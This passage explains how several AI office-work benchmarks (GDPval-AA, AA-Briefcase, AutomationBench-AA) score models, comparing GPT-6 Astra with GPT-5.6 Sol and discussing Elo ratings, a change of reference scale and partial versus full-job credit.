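OpenAI's GDPval takes a more direct approach, using economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, with 220 tasks. A model receives a task and produces the files a professional might hand in. A panel of AI models compares the work of two models at a time, and the results determine each model's Elo rating. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins.

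In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test, but 6 points above it on the overall index. By the usual Elo formula, Astra's work would win about 44 percent of comparisons between the two. On AA-Briefcase, which also tests office work, Astra led by about 90 points, which corresponds to winning about 63 percent of comparisons.

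A company that upgraded because of the overall index might therefore get worse results on some kinds of work. One possible reason is that GPT-6 Astra took fewer steps, averaging 24 per GDPval-AA task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fewer steps can save money, so the newer model could still suit a firm that cares more about cost than quality.

GDPval-AA is no longer part of the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis still reports it separately. In June 2026, the firm set the work of human experts at 1,000 points on the test's scale. Since September, the reference point has been an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. The new scale still ranks models, but a score no longer shows directly how a model compares with a human expert.

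Even these tests simplify paid work. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in projects that last several simulated weeks, with thousands of documents. But a model does each task separately, and its earlier mistakes don't carry over, because Artificial Analysis may supply the same standard files to every model in later weeks. The model also can't ask questions or respond to feedback, as an employee or freelancer normally would.

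How useful a model looks also depends on whether half-finished work has value. AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine business jobs across several office programs, gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit if it breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 percent, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6 percent of the jobs. The lower figure is the relevant one for a firm that wants to hand over whole jobs without checking them.
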